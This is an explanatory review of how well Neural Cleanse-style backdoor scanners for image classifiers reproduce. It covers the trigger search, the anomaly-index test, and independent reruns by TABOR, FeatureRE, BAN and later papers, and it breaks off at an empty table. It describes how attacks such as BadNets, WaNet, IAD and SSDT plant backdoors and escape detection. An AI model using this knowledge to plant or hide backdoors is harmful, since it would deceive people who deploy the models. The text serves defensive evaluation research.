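# How well Neural Cleanse-style backdoor scanners reproduce: original claims, independent benchmarks and how to test them

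## How a Neural Cleanse-style scanner reaches its verdict

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and stays dormant until an input contains a particular trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a small white square in one corner. The classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly but assigns any picture with the square to the target class, which the attacker chose. People who download a trained model or pay another company to train one therefore have reason to inspect it before using it.

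The scanner proposed in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches, for each class in turn, for the smallest patch that sends every image to that class. It flags the model as backdoored if one class needs an unusually small patch. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) described it as perhaps the only method that could inspect a model without access to its training data, but also reported that it failed on most of the backdoored models built for that study. *Neural Cleanse* had reported a correct verdict on every model in its main test. Such results are hard to compare, partly because the method has several adjustable steps and "detected" can mean several things.

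### The backdoor and the shortcut it creates

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the usual way to plant a backdoor. The attacker stamps a trigger on some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class and trains the network on them along with the rest. Wang and colleagues did this to a classifier that sorts 32×32-pixel images of German traffic signs into 43 classes. Their trigger was a white 4×4-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and their poisoning ratio (the share of training images that carry the trigger) was 10%. The backdoored model classified 97.4% of stamped test images as the target class. It classified 96.5% of unstamped images correctly, compared with 96.8% for a model trained on clean data.

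Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because that gap is so small. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the network without a backdoor, and sometimes lower. The other figure, 97.4%, is the attack success rate. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) compute this rate on stamped test images from every class except the target. Excluding the target class is sensible because its images would count as successes even without the trigger.

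The scanner relies on a side effect of this training. Normally it takes a large change to make pictures of 42 different traffic signs all look like the forty-third. A backdoor opens a shortcut: the attacker's own trigger already does the job, so the smallest change that works for the target class cannot be larger than that trigger. Wang and colleagues write this as

δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other class i,

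where δ(all→t) is the smallest change that moves all images to the target class t, and |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger.

The first half of that line is more certain than the second. It follows almost entirely from logic, except that a trigger that works on 97.4% of images does not move all of them. The second half assumes that the attacker chose a small trigger and that no untouched class is easy to reach, and either assumption can be false. It also assumes that the backdoor works on images of any class. For a trigger that affects only one source class, Wang and colleagues proposed searching every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes unless a more efficient search reduces it.

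### Searching for the smallest trigger

To run the scan, a user needs the trained model with its weights, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and computing time, usually on a graphics processor. The search needs the weights to compute gradients back through the network to the input image. The user does not need the poisoned training set or any example of the trigger.

The search needs a description of a patch that can change by small steps. Wang and colleagues write a stamped image as

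x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

x is the clean image and Δ is the pattern, which gives a colour for each pixel. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, shared by all colour channels. At 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and at 0 the pixel stays as it was. Values in between blend the two. For example, at m = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern of brightness 255 becomes 131. Real attackers mostly use masks of zeros and ones, but the scanner allows values in between because gradient descent needs values it can adjust gradually.

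For each candidate class y the scanner then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. In this expression f(x') is the model's prediction for the stamped image. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives class y a low probability and falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. The second term is the mask norm |m|, the sum of the mask's values, multiplied by the mask weight λ.

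The norm measures the size of a recovered trigger only loosely, because a low norm can come from a faint trigger spread over many pixels as well as from a small opaque one. For example, an opaque 4×4 square and a tint of strength 0.1 over 160 pixels both have a norm of 16.

The two terms pull against each other. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the patch no longer changes the model's answer; if it is too low, the patch works but is bigger than it has to be. No single value suits every class and model, so Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the optimization, with the condition that more than 99% of the clean images end up in the candidate class. Guo and colleagues spell out a rule of this kind for the weights in TABOR: start each weight low, measure the share of images that the current patch misdirects, multiply the weights by a fixed step if that share has reached a threshold, and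 divide them by the same step if it has not. The effect is to squeeze the patch for as long as it goes on working and to let it grow again when it stops. (Starting values, learning rates and numbers of steps come under the optimization settings.)

The 99% condition ensures that the trigger works and makes the norms of different classes comparable. Suppose the search for one class stops early with a patch that moves only 80% of the images into that class. Its norm will probably be lower than that of a patch that moves 99%, so the class may look suspicious in the final comparison only because its optimization was unfinished. Someone who reruns the method should therefore record the success rate of every recovered patch next to its norm.

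The optimizer always returns a candidate trigger, even for a clean model. Guo and colleagues examined the patterns it returned for one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier. Besides the planted trigger, they found scattered specks, very large patches, and compact patches that happened to cover the sign itself. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane" in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Depending on the random starting point, the search found a pattern close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a shape that probably represented a wing the other 40%. A wing-like patch also solves the optimization problem, and it may be no smaller than the patches for the other classes.

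Scanning time grows with the number of classes. On a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on one Nvidia Titan X, or 5.2 hours in total, and they estimated that a full scan of their largest models would take up to 17 days. To shorten the scan, they stopped the search early for all classes, ranked the classes by the norms reached so far, and finished the optimization only for the 100 classes with the smallest norms and another 100 drawn at random, which show how much the norms of ordinary classes vary. This cut the time for the face recognition model from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

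### From norms to an alarm

The search produces one norm for each class. The scanner then tests whether the smallest norm is unusually small, using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The median absolute deviation is the median of the norms' distances from their own median. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its norm from the median norm, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. If the norms are normally distributed, the constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations.

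A model with ten classes might have norms of 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11 and 54, and their median is 6.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 9.64, the divisor for every class.

| Class | Mask norm | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 54 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 60 | 9 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 62 | 7 | 0.73 |
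| 4 | 65 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 68 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 70 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 72 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 75 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 78 | 9 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 80 | 11 | 1.14 |

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. Class 1 easily meets both conditions, so the scanner reports that the model is backdoored, with class 1 as the target. A class with a norm of 130 would also have an index above 2, but it would not be flagged, because an unusually large patch only means that it is hard to make the model predict that class. If the other nine norms stayed the same, class 1 would not be flagged at any norm of 50 or more.

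The ordinary mean and standard deviation would have worked less well. The outlier lowers the mean to 64.5 and raises the standard deviation to about 18, so class 1 would be less than three standard deviations from the mean.

A score above the threshold of 2 is interpreted as a probability above 95% that the point is an outlier, but this holds only for a single value drawn from a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues note that mask norms cannot be negative and that their distribution is skewed. The scan also tests every class at once, so what a score above 2 implies depends on the number of classes.

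The index also relies on most classes being untouched. If five of the ten classes in the example had backdoors, with norms of 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19, and the rest had norms of 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80, the median would drop to 44.5, the median distance would rise to 28, and the smallest class would score only 0.71. No class would come near the threshold, although half of them would have tiny triggers. In practice, the index becomes unreliable well before half the classes have backdoors. On the traffic-sign model, this happened once Wang and colleagues had planted separate backdoors in more than 8 of the 43 classes.

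Several later scanners keep the idea of recovering a trigger by optimization and alter other parts:

- TABOR, the method of Guo and colleagues, adds penalties for patches that are large, scattered, padded with needless pixels or placed over the main object, and it replaces the mask norm with a score that combines a patch's size, its smoothness and how well it works.
- ABS, the method of Liu and colleagues, first varies the activations of single neurons inside the network to find those that push one class's output up on every image, and then recovers a trigger only for those neurons.
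- FeatureRE, from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), applies the mask and pattern to the network's internal features instead of its pixels, and optimizes them together with a function that transforms the input image.

### Four results that authors call success

A scanner can flag a backdoored model, name the right target class, recover the attacker's trigger, and provide what is needed to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues aimed to do all four, and grouped the first two as detection. Later authors often report results for only one, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on another.

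Flagging is the weakest claim, a yes or no about the whole model, and it can be right for the wrong reason. If the planted backdoor leads to class 7 and the scanner flags class 3, counting flagged models still treats this as a success. Guo and colleagues separated four cases: the scanner flags only the correct class, flags it along with innocent ones, flags only a wrong class, or gives the wrong verdict on the whole model. The second case is common enough to matter. On the face recognition model with 1,283 classes, the scan by Wang and colleagues flagged the true target and 23 other classes. They considered this harmless because those classes were easier to reach and repairing them reduced accuracy only slightly. But a user who wants to know what the attacker intended would have 24 candidates to sort through.

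A recovered trigger can closely match the original or differ from it in size and position. For the traffic-sign model, the recovered patch was in the same corner as the original white square and had a norm of 14.7, compared with 16 for the original. Wang and colleagues also scanned a face recognition model that another group had attacked with a different technique, Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. The original trigger was a square with a norm of 3,481. The search returned a patch with a norm of 311 in another part of the image, and this patch activated the backdoor just as well.

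Guo and colleagues measure how closely the recovered trigger visually matches the true one by comparing their masks. Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the true trigger, recall is the share of the true trigger that the recovered mask covers, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If the scanner recovers 12 opaque pixels, all inside a true trigger of 16, precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86. The 311-norm patch would score badly by this measure, even though it was enough to expose the backdoor.

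A scanner can also recover the correct triggers but fail to flag the infected classes. When Wang and colleagues infected many classes of the traffic-sign model, the scanner recovered a correct trigger for every infected class, but the anomaly index no longer singled those classes out. Whether that scan counts as a success depends on whether one evaluates the triggers or the alarm.

Removing a backdoor changes the model, so Guo and colleagues' overview treats it separately from detection. The most effective repair in *Neural Cleanse* was unlearning. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training data, stamped the recovered trigger on 20% of those images, kept their correct labels and trained the model for one more pass. On the traffic-sign model, this lowered the attack success rate from 97.4% to 0.14% and accuracy on clean images from 96.5% to 92.9%.

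A successful repair is poor evidence that the scanner found the right trigger, because extra training on clean images alone can also repair some models. It cut the attack success rate on the two Trojan Attack models from 99.9% to 10.9% and from 97.6% to zero. Backdoors planted by the *BadNets* recipe still had success rates above 93% after the same training.

The measured success of a repair also depends on which trigger the evaluator uses. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of the first Trojan Attack model, the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. In practice, a defender has only the recovered trigger to test with and would have judged the model nearly safe.

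### Rates over a collection of models

Benchmarks mostly report how well a scanner flags backdoored models across a collection of models. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Neither rate is informative alone, since a scanner that flags every model has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%.

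The number of models tested limits how precisely either rate can be measured. The main test in *Neural Cleanse* used six backdoored models, so one miss would have lowered the detection rate by 17 percentage points. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models.

For someone who screens models from public sources, the false positive rate can matter more than the detection rate. Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99.

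The detection rate and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold. Suppose each model is given the anomaly index of its smallest-norm class, and four backdoored models have indices of 5.6, 3.1, 1.8 and 1.2, while four clean models have 2.3, 1.6, 1.4 and 0.9. With a threshold of 2, the detection rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises the detection rate to 75% and the false positive rate to 50%.

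The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids the choice. It is the probability that a randomly picked backdoored model scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. The example has 16 such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A scanner that guesses gets 0.5. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) reports AUCs of 0.96 on German traffic signs and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

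A detection rate cannot be calculated from an AUC without the individual models' scores. For example, if every backdoored model in a collection had an index of 1.8 and every clean one had an index of 1.2, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but Neural Cleanse would flag none of the models at its usual threshold of 2.

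## What the original paper reported and what later authors got when they reran it

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models and the clean versions of the same models, and reported that it classified all of them correctly. Later authors have mostly run it as a baseline for evaluating a new scanner or attack. Their detection rates are close to the original result for small patch triggers, but range from 0% to 100% for other kinds of trigger, and the papers only partly explain why.

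### The evaluation of 2019

Wang and colleagues used the BadNets method to plant four of the six backdoors, in classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and two sets of faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). For each classifier, they stamped a white square covering 1% to 2% of the picture in the bottom right corner of 10% to 20% of the training images. They got the other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, from the Trojan Attack team with the backdoors already in place. The triggers in those models covered 7% of the picture.

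| Model | Classes | Trigger | Attack success rate | Accuracy, backdoored / clean model | Mask norm, original / recovered | Innocent classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4×4 square | 99.9% | 98.5% / 98.9% | 16 / 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 4×4 square | 97.4% | 96.5% / 96.8% | 16 / 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 5×5 square | 97.2% | 97.5% / 98.1% | 25 / 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 24×24 square | 97.0% | 95.7% / 98.3% | 576 / 171 | 0 |
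| Trojan Square | 2,622 | square | 99.9% | 70.8% / 77.2% | 3,481 / 311 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | text and symbol | 97.6% | 71.4% / 77.2% | 3,598 / 574 | 0 |

All the backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones had an index below 2. Wang and colleagues had used the training images to search for triggers, but users rarely have those images, so they repeated the experiment with half of each test set. The indices for both groups stayed in the same ranges.

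The scan flagged the correct target class in all six models, but in two of them it also flagged other classes. In the backdoored YouTube Face model, the full scan flagged 23 non-target classes and a shortened scan flagged 9, though the model's index was almost the same (3.91 and 3.92). No class in the clean YouTube Face model scored above 2. One model of each kind is too few to tell whether the poisoned training made those 23 classes easier to reach or whether the scan would also flag some classes in a second clean model, which would be a false alarm.

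The recovered patches for the first three models were nearly as large as the attacker's squares. The recovered patch for PubFig was less than a third of the size of the attacker's, and the norms for the two Trojan Attack models were 9% and 16% of the original. Smaller norms help the scanner because they make the target class stand out more.

### How much six models can show

Six detections out of six give an observed detection rate of 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate starts at 54%. This lower bound is the rate p at which six detections in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, so p⁶ = 0.025 and p = 0.54. A scanner that misses almost half of all backdoored models could have produced this result with some luck.

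The evidence on false positives is even weaker. Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark started from the same clean face recognition model, so the test included only five different clean models. None of the five was falsely flagged, which gives an interval for the false positive rate of 0% to 52%.

These intervals are also valid only if the tested models are a random sample of those a user will meet. This sample was not random, because Wang and colleagues picked the tasks and every trigger was a fixed pattern stamped on a small part of the image. Testing more such models would narrow the intervals but give no information about triggers that tint or warp the whole image.

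Neural Cleanse also reports tests on four more models, one for each BadNets task, with a square of randomly coloured pixels as the trigger instead of the white square. It detected the backdoor in all four. Including them would bring the total to ten detections out of ten and raise the lower end of the interval to 69%. It also detected the backdoors when the trigger on the traffic signs was a triangle or a checkerboard.

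### Failures that Wang and colleagues found themselves

Wang and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the method fails. On the traffic signs, they enlarged the white square from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels. When the square was larger than 14×14, about 19% of the image, the norm for the target class no longer stood out from those of the other classes, and the index dropped below 2.

That limit applies only to the traffic-sign model. It depends on how large a patch the untouched classes need, which Wang and colleagues expect to grow with the number of classes. They could still detect triggers that covered 39% of the image on YouTube Face, which has 1,283 classes, and up to 18% on MNIST, which has 10.

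The number of infected classes the scanner can handle also varies between models. It handled up to 8 of 43 classes on the traffic signs, 3 of 10 on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face.

An attacker can also give one target class several triggers. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class. One scan found and repaired only one of them, but after three rounds of scanning and repair, all nine had success rates below 5%. A single scan was enough here to detect that the model had a backdoor, but repairing a model after only one scan may leave working triggers behind.

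Neural Cleanse searched over pairs of classes to detect a backdoor that affects only one source class. The search worked, but it was tested on only one model, trained on MNIST, the easiest dataset. Later results on backdoors of this kind are much worse.

### TABOR as a stand-in in the FeatureRE paper

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* does not include Neural Cleanse among its baselines. The most similar baseline is TABOR, which solves the same mask-and-pattern problem with additional penalties. TABOR is a reasonable substitute because when Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran both scanners on the same models in *BAN*, the results never differed by more than 3 models out of 20.

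The FeatureRE tests cover more than patch attacks. The filter attack applies an Instagram colour filter to the picture. WaNet warps the picture slightly. The input-aware dynamic attack (IAD) uses a second neural network to generate a different trigger for each picture. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Dataset, architecture | Attack | Backdoored + clean models | TABOR | FeatureRE |
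|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | WaNet | 10 + 10 | 30% / 20% | 90% / 10% |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | WaNet | 10 + 10 | 20% / 20% | 80% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | BadNets | 20 + 20 | 100% / 15% | 100% / 5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Filter | 20 + 20 | 25% / 15% | 90% / 5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | WaNet | 20 + 20 | 15% / 15% | 90% / 5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | IAD | 20 + 20 | 15% / 15% | 95% / 5% |

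On CIFAR-10, TABOR flagged as many clean models as it did models backdoored with WaNet or IAD, so its flags did not help tell those backdoored models from clean ones. On BadNets, it detected as many backdoored models as FeatureRE but raised two more false alarms.

The FeatureRE paper ran the baselines with the default settings from their original papers and gave every scanner 10 clean images per class. That number suits FeatureRE, whose accuracy in the paper's tests fell sharply below 10 images per class and hardly changed above it. The paper notes that similar scanners commonly need hundreds of images. TABOR still found all 20 BadNets models, but having so few images may have made it miss some of the harder models.

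### Neural Cleanse as a baseline for BAN

Xu and colleagues report the most Neural Cleanse results of any of these papers. Their own scanner, BAN, slightly alters a model's weights to raise its error on clean images. A backdoored model then tends to misclassify those images as the target class. BAN also searches for a mask that separates the internal features used for ordinary classification from those that may belong to a backdoor.

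They ran Neural Cleanse with the code and default settings of TrojanZoo, an open-source collection of attacks and defences. The search used 1% of the training images, 100 passes over them and a learning rate of 0.01. Besides BadNets, WaNet and IAD, they tested:

- Blend, which mixes random noise into the whole picture at a strength of 0.2;
- Bpp, which reduces the number of colours in the picture and dithers the result;
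- Adap-Blend (labelled Adap-Patch in their results), which trains the model on randomly chosen halves of the trigger and uses the full trigger in the attack;
- SSDT, whose trigger varies between pictures and works only on one source class.

Every percentage below comes from 20 models. The first figure in each cell is for Neural Cleanse and the second for BAN.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | GTSRB, ResNet18 |
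|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 100% | 90% / 95% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Blend | 100% / 90% | 95% / 85% | 100% / 100% | – |
| WaNet | 55% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 65% / 95% | 40% / 100% |
| IAD | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 95% | 0% / 100% |
| Bpp | 0% / 100% | 45% / 90% | 0% / 100% | 65% / 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 90% / 100% | – | – | – |
| SSDT | 0% / 100% | – | – | – |
| No backdoor (false positives) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | – |

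The BadNets row amounts to an independent replication of the 2019 result. Neural Cleanse caught 76 of 80 backdoored models, a detection rate of 95% (exact 95% confidence interval: 88% to 99%). It flagged none of the 60 clean models, so the interval for the false positive rate extends up to 6%. These estimates are far more precise than any the original models could give, but they apply to 3×3-pixel patches on small images.

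Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, taken over the CIFAR-10 rows from BadNets to Bpp and the three rows of clean models, on which the scanner scored 100%. Its detection rate on the backdoored models in those rows is 53% (158 of 300). Excluding the clean models lowers BAN's average from 97.2% to 96.7%. Anyone who quotes a baseline figure from such a table should check whether it includes clean models.

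### Where two papers ran the same experiment

FeatureRE allows the best comparison because its developers and Xu and colleagues both tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same architectures. Both also used the same BadNets settings, with a 3×3 patch on 5% of the training images. The table gives accuracy over backdoored and clean models together so that the two sets of results are on the same scale. Each rerun figure combines the row's 20 backdoored models with the 20 clean models of the same architecture.

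| Attack | Architecture | FeatureRE's accuracy in its own paper | In the rerun by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet18 | 97.5% | 80% |
| WaNet | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| IAD | ResNet18 | 95% | 82.5% |
| BadNets | VGG16 | 95% | 75% |
| WaNet | VGG16 | 90% | 72.5% |
| IAD | VGG16 | 90% | 62.5% |

The rerun's results are lower in every row. On ResNet18, FeatureRE caught 20 of 20 BadNets models in the original paper and 14 of 20 in the rerun. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 1 in 50 such comparisons. Chance could plausibly explain the drops for WaNet (from 18 to 15) and IAD (from 19 to 15) if each row is considered separately.

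Xu and colleagues explain part of this. FeatureRE's default settings did not work for them even on BadNets, so they relaxed the limits on mask size and on how far the triggered image may differ from the original. They suspect the defaults were too strict. They also argue that a BadNets patch leaves a weaker mark in a network's internal features than WaNet or IAD does, so a scanner that looks for strong features may miss it. But that argument does not explain why FeatureRE's developers caught all 20 BadNets models with the defaults.

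Preprocessing is one possible explanation, though neither group tested it. The appendix to *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* specifies that FeatureRE measures the distance between original and triggered images after normalizing the pixel values. If a model was trained with a different normalization, the same threshold would allow a larger or smaller change to the image.

TABOR caught all 20 BadNets models in both the FeatureRE and BAN tests. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, it caught 3 of 20 models in the FeatureRE tests and 8 of 20 in the BAN tests. It also falsely flagged 3 of 20 clean ResNet18 models in the FeatureRE tests and none in the BAN tests. The number of clean images may account for some of these differences, since one set of tests used 10 per class (100 images) and the other used 1% of the training set (500 images). The code and the trained models also differed, and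 differences of this size between groups of 20 can arise by chance.

In the Bpp row, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the ResNet18 or DenseNet121 models on CIFAR-10, 9 of 20 VGG16 models, and 13 of 20 ResNet18 models on traffic signs. Nobody has explained these differences. The scanner's settings were the same throughout, so either the attack left a different backdoor in each architecture or the default search suited some models better than others.

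### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still include Neural Cleanse, among them the attack papers *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) and *Checkerboard* (2026), and the defence papers *Isolate Trigger* (2025) and *CLIP-Inspector* (2026). *CLIP-Inspector* deals with prompt-tuned CLIP models. CLIP matches pictures to text, and prompt tuning adapts it to a new task by training only a small set of input vectors.

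| Source | Backdoors tested | Neural Cleanse setup | Neural Cleanse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* | Planted through the rounding of weights during compression | Outlier test described as mean absolute deviation | Detects most backdoored models |
| *Isolate Trigger* | Several, including BadNets and sine waves | Modified with tanh, a function that bounds the optimized values | One of several baselines, which often combine high accuracy with a low true positive rate |
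| *CLIP-Inspector* | BadCLIP, Blended, SIBA and WaNet | Mask weight adjusted during the search | Average mask size of 575 to 4,896, against 9,875 for clean models |
| *Checkerboard* | Faint pattern over the whole image, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 | Original protocol | Anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12, so no alarm |

Small differences in these setups can change whether a model is flagged as backdoored. Neural Cleanse divides by the median absolute deviation, while the quantization paper describes using the mean absolute deviation. This may be a wording error, but if the code also uses the mean, the scores are on a different scale. For the ten norms in the earlier worked example, the backdoored class's index would drop from 5.60 to 3.47.

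*Isolate Trigger* attributes the low true positive rates to the small number of backdoored classes, so its accuracy figures probably count classes rather than models. Counted that way, a scanner that never flags a class would score 90% on a ten-class model with one target class. Class-level accuracy is therefore not comparable with the model-level rates for FeatureRE or BAN.

*CLIP-Inspector* argues that Neural Cleanse does not separate clean from backdoored models by shortcut behaviour, since it finds a trigger with a success rate above 99% for every class. But Neural Cleanse requires its triggers to reach 99%, and its verdict depends on the mask norms, which do differ. They average 575 for Blended and 9,875 for clean models. These averages do not give a detection rate, but the anomaly index might have caught some of these backdoors.

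### Poor tuning or a broken assumption

The rates may be low because authors put less effort into the baseline than into their own method, or because the newer attacks break the assumption that a small patch can reproduce the backdoor.

There is good evidence that default settings can misrepresent how well a scanner works. With its defaults, Unicorn, a later scanner from the developers of FeatureRE, flagged every model that Xu and colleagues gave it, including clean ones, and they had to tighten its constraints. They also found that BTI-DBF, a 2024 scanner, has a flaw that lets its feature mask fill up with ones during the search. Adding a penalty on the mask's size raised its detections from 5 to 18 of the 20 models backdoored with BadNets, and from none to all 20 of those backdoored with Blend. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research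 programme, also lists the need for careful tuning as a drawback of trigger inversion.

Xu and colleagues adjusted FeatureRE and Unicorn, repaired BTI-DBF and chose BAN's noise level separately for each dataset, but they ran Neural Cleanse and TABOR with TrojanZoo's default settings. A tuned version of Neural Cleanse might therefore do better on WaNet and Bpp than their results show.

Poor tuning is a much less convincing explanation for the failures on IAD. With the same default settings, Neural Cleanse caught 76 of 80 BadNets models but none of the 80 IAD models. IAD gives each picture its own trigger and trains the model so that a trigger made for one picture does not work on another. Whatever the mask weight or learning rate, Neural Cleanse searches for a single patch that works on all pictures, and there may be no unusually small patch to find. It also caught none of the 20 SSDT models.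 SSDT also restricts the attack to one source class, which the standard search over target classes cannot handle.

A large trigger does not by itself defeat the scanner, however, so the assumption needs careful wording. Blend spreads noise over the entire picture. Written as a mask, it has the value 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, which gives a norm of about 205, more than that of the 14×14 square that marked the limit on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse still caught 59 of 60 Blend models, probably because the network had learned a backdoor that a much smaller patch could also activate, as in PubFig and Trojan Square.

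This also weakens the explanation in *Checkerboard*, which attributes the failure to the scanner's preference for sparse, localized triggers. Its pattern is dense and faint, but so is Blend's. A better test of the assumption would be to compare the norm of the smallest effective patch for the target class with the norms for the other classes. If the target class has the smallest norm but its anomaly index is below 2, a different threshold or a longer search might help. If its norm is in the middle of the others, the backdoor has left no shortcut that Neural Cleanse can detect.

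WaNet and Bpp fall between these cases, with detection rates of 40% to 65%. Some of these models therefore do contain a small effective patch, but for the rest we can't tell from the counts alone whether the search failed or there was no such patch to find. Xu and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so another group could tune Neural Cleanse on half of these models and measure its detection rate on the other half.

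The same caution applies to the new scanners. BAN's 97% was reported by the people who designed it and chose its settings, and so was FeatureRE's 93% average before the rerun. BAN seems sensitive to one of those settings, the penalty on its feature mask. When Xu and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.7 to 0.8 in a CIFAR-10 example, the mask's norm fell from 7,898 to 597, and they chose 0.75. A user with a different architecture would have to find a suitable penalty again.

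Xu and colleagues also have not tested BAN against an attacker who knows how it works. Adap-Blend and SSDT both predate BAN, so neither was designed to evade it. The FeatureRE paper does test an attack on its own method, which trains the model to entangle backdoor features with ordinary ones. The attack cut FeatureRE's detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

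## Choosing the optimization settings: learning rate, mask weight, number of steps and clean images

A scan can miss a backdoor even when the search returns a working patch for every class. In the earlier ten-class example, the target class had a norm of 15 and an anomaly index of 5.60. Suppose poor settings produce a patch with a norm of 50 for that class instead. The median norm stays at 69 and the divisor at 9.64, so the target class is only 19 below the median and its index falls to 1.97. That is just under the threshold of 2, so the scanner reports the model as clean.

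Errors in the other classes can do as much damage. Suppose the search finds the target's patch at 15 but leaves the nine clean classes at 30, 42, 55, 62, 76, 83, 95, 108 and 120. The median is 69 again, but the divisor rises to 39.3, and the target's index falls to 1.37.

If a setting doubles every norm, the verdict stays the same, because the distances from the median and the divisor both double. Settings distort the verdict when they affect the target class differently from the rest or add random differences between classes.

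### Default values in the public code

Wang (2018) published the search code for Neural Cleanse in *visualizer.py*. TrojanVision's *model inspection* page lists several corresponding defaults for TrojanZoo. Entries marked "BAN tests" are the values Xu and colleagues used when they ran TrojanZoo's version.

| Setting | Wang's code | TrojanZoo |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | User must choose | 0.01 (BAN tests) |
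| Number of steps | User must choose | 100 passes over the images (BAN tests) |
| Clean images | User must supply | 1% of the training set (BAN tests) |
| Factor for raising λ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Patience (steps before λ changes) | 10 | 10 |
| Success threshold | 99% | 99% |
| Early-stop threshold | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Wang's code uses the Adam optimizer with decay rates of 0.5 and 0.9, and minibatches of 32 images. The user must also choose the initial λ, the starting mask and pattern, and the number of minibatches in a step. The code returns the smallest mask that reached the 99% threshold. If no mask reached it, the code returns the last one without a warning, so an unfinished search can go unnoticed.

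The file contains two errors that affect reuse. A stray comma after the default factor of 1.5 makes Python read it as a tuple instead of a number, so the program stops with an error unless the user passes the factor explicitly. A comment also gives the factor for lowering λ as the square root of 1.5, which is 1.22, but the code uses 1.5 to the power of 1.5, which is 1.84. A scanner written from the comment would therefore lower λ more slowly than the code does.

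BackdoorBench, another open-source benchmark, implements Neural Cleanse in *defense.nc*. This routine takes its settings as arguments and fixes the random seed. It then searches for a trigger for each class, and fine-tunes the model if one of them counts as a real backdoor trigger. A description of an experiment as "Neural Cleanse from BackdoorBench" is therefore incomplete without the argument values and the seed.

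### How the mask weight changes during a search

λ starts at zero, so nothing limits the mask while the optimizer looks for a patch that works. After ten steps in a row with a success rate of at least 99%, λ takes the initial value that the user chose. From then on, ten successful steps in a row multiply λ by 1.5, and ten unsuccessful steps in a row divide it by 1.84. With an initial value of 0.001, a search might go like this:

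| Step | What has just happened | New λ |
|---|---|---|
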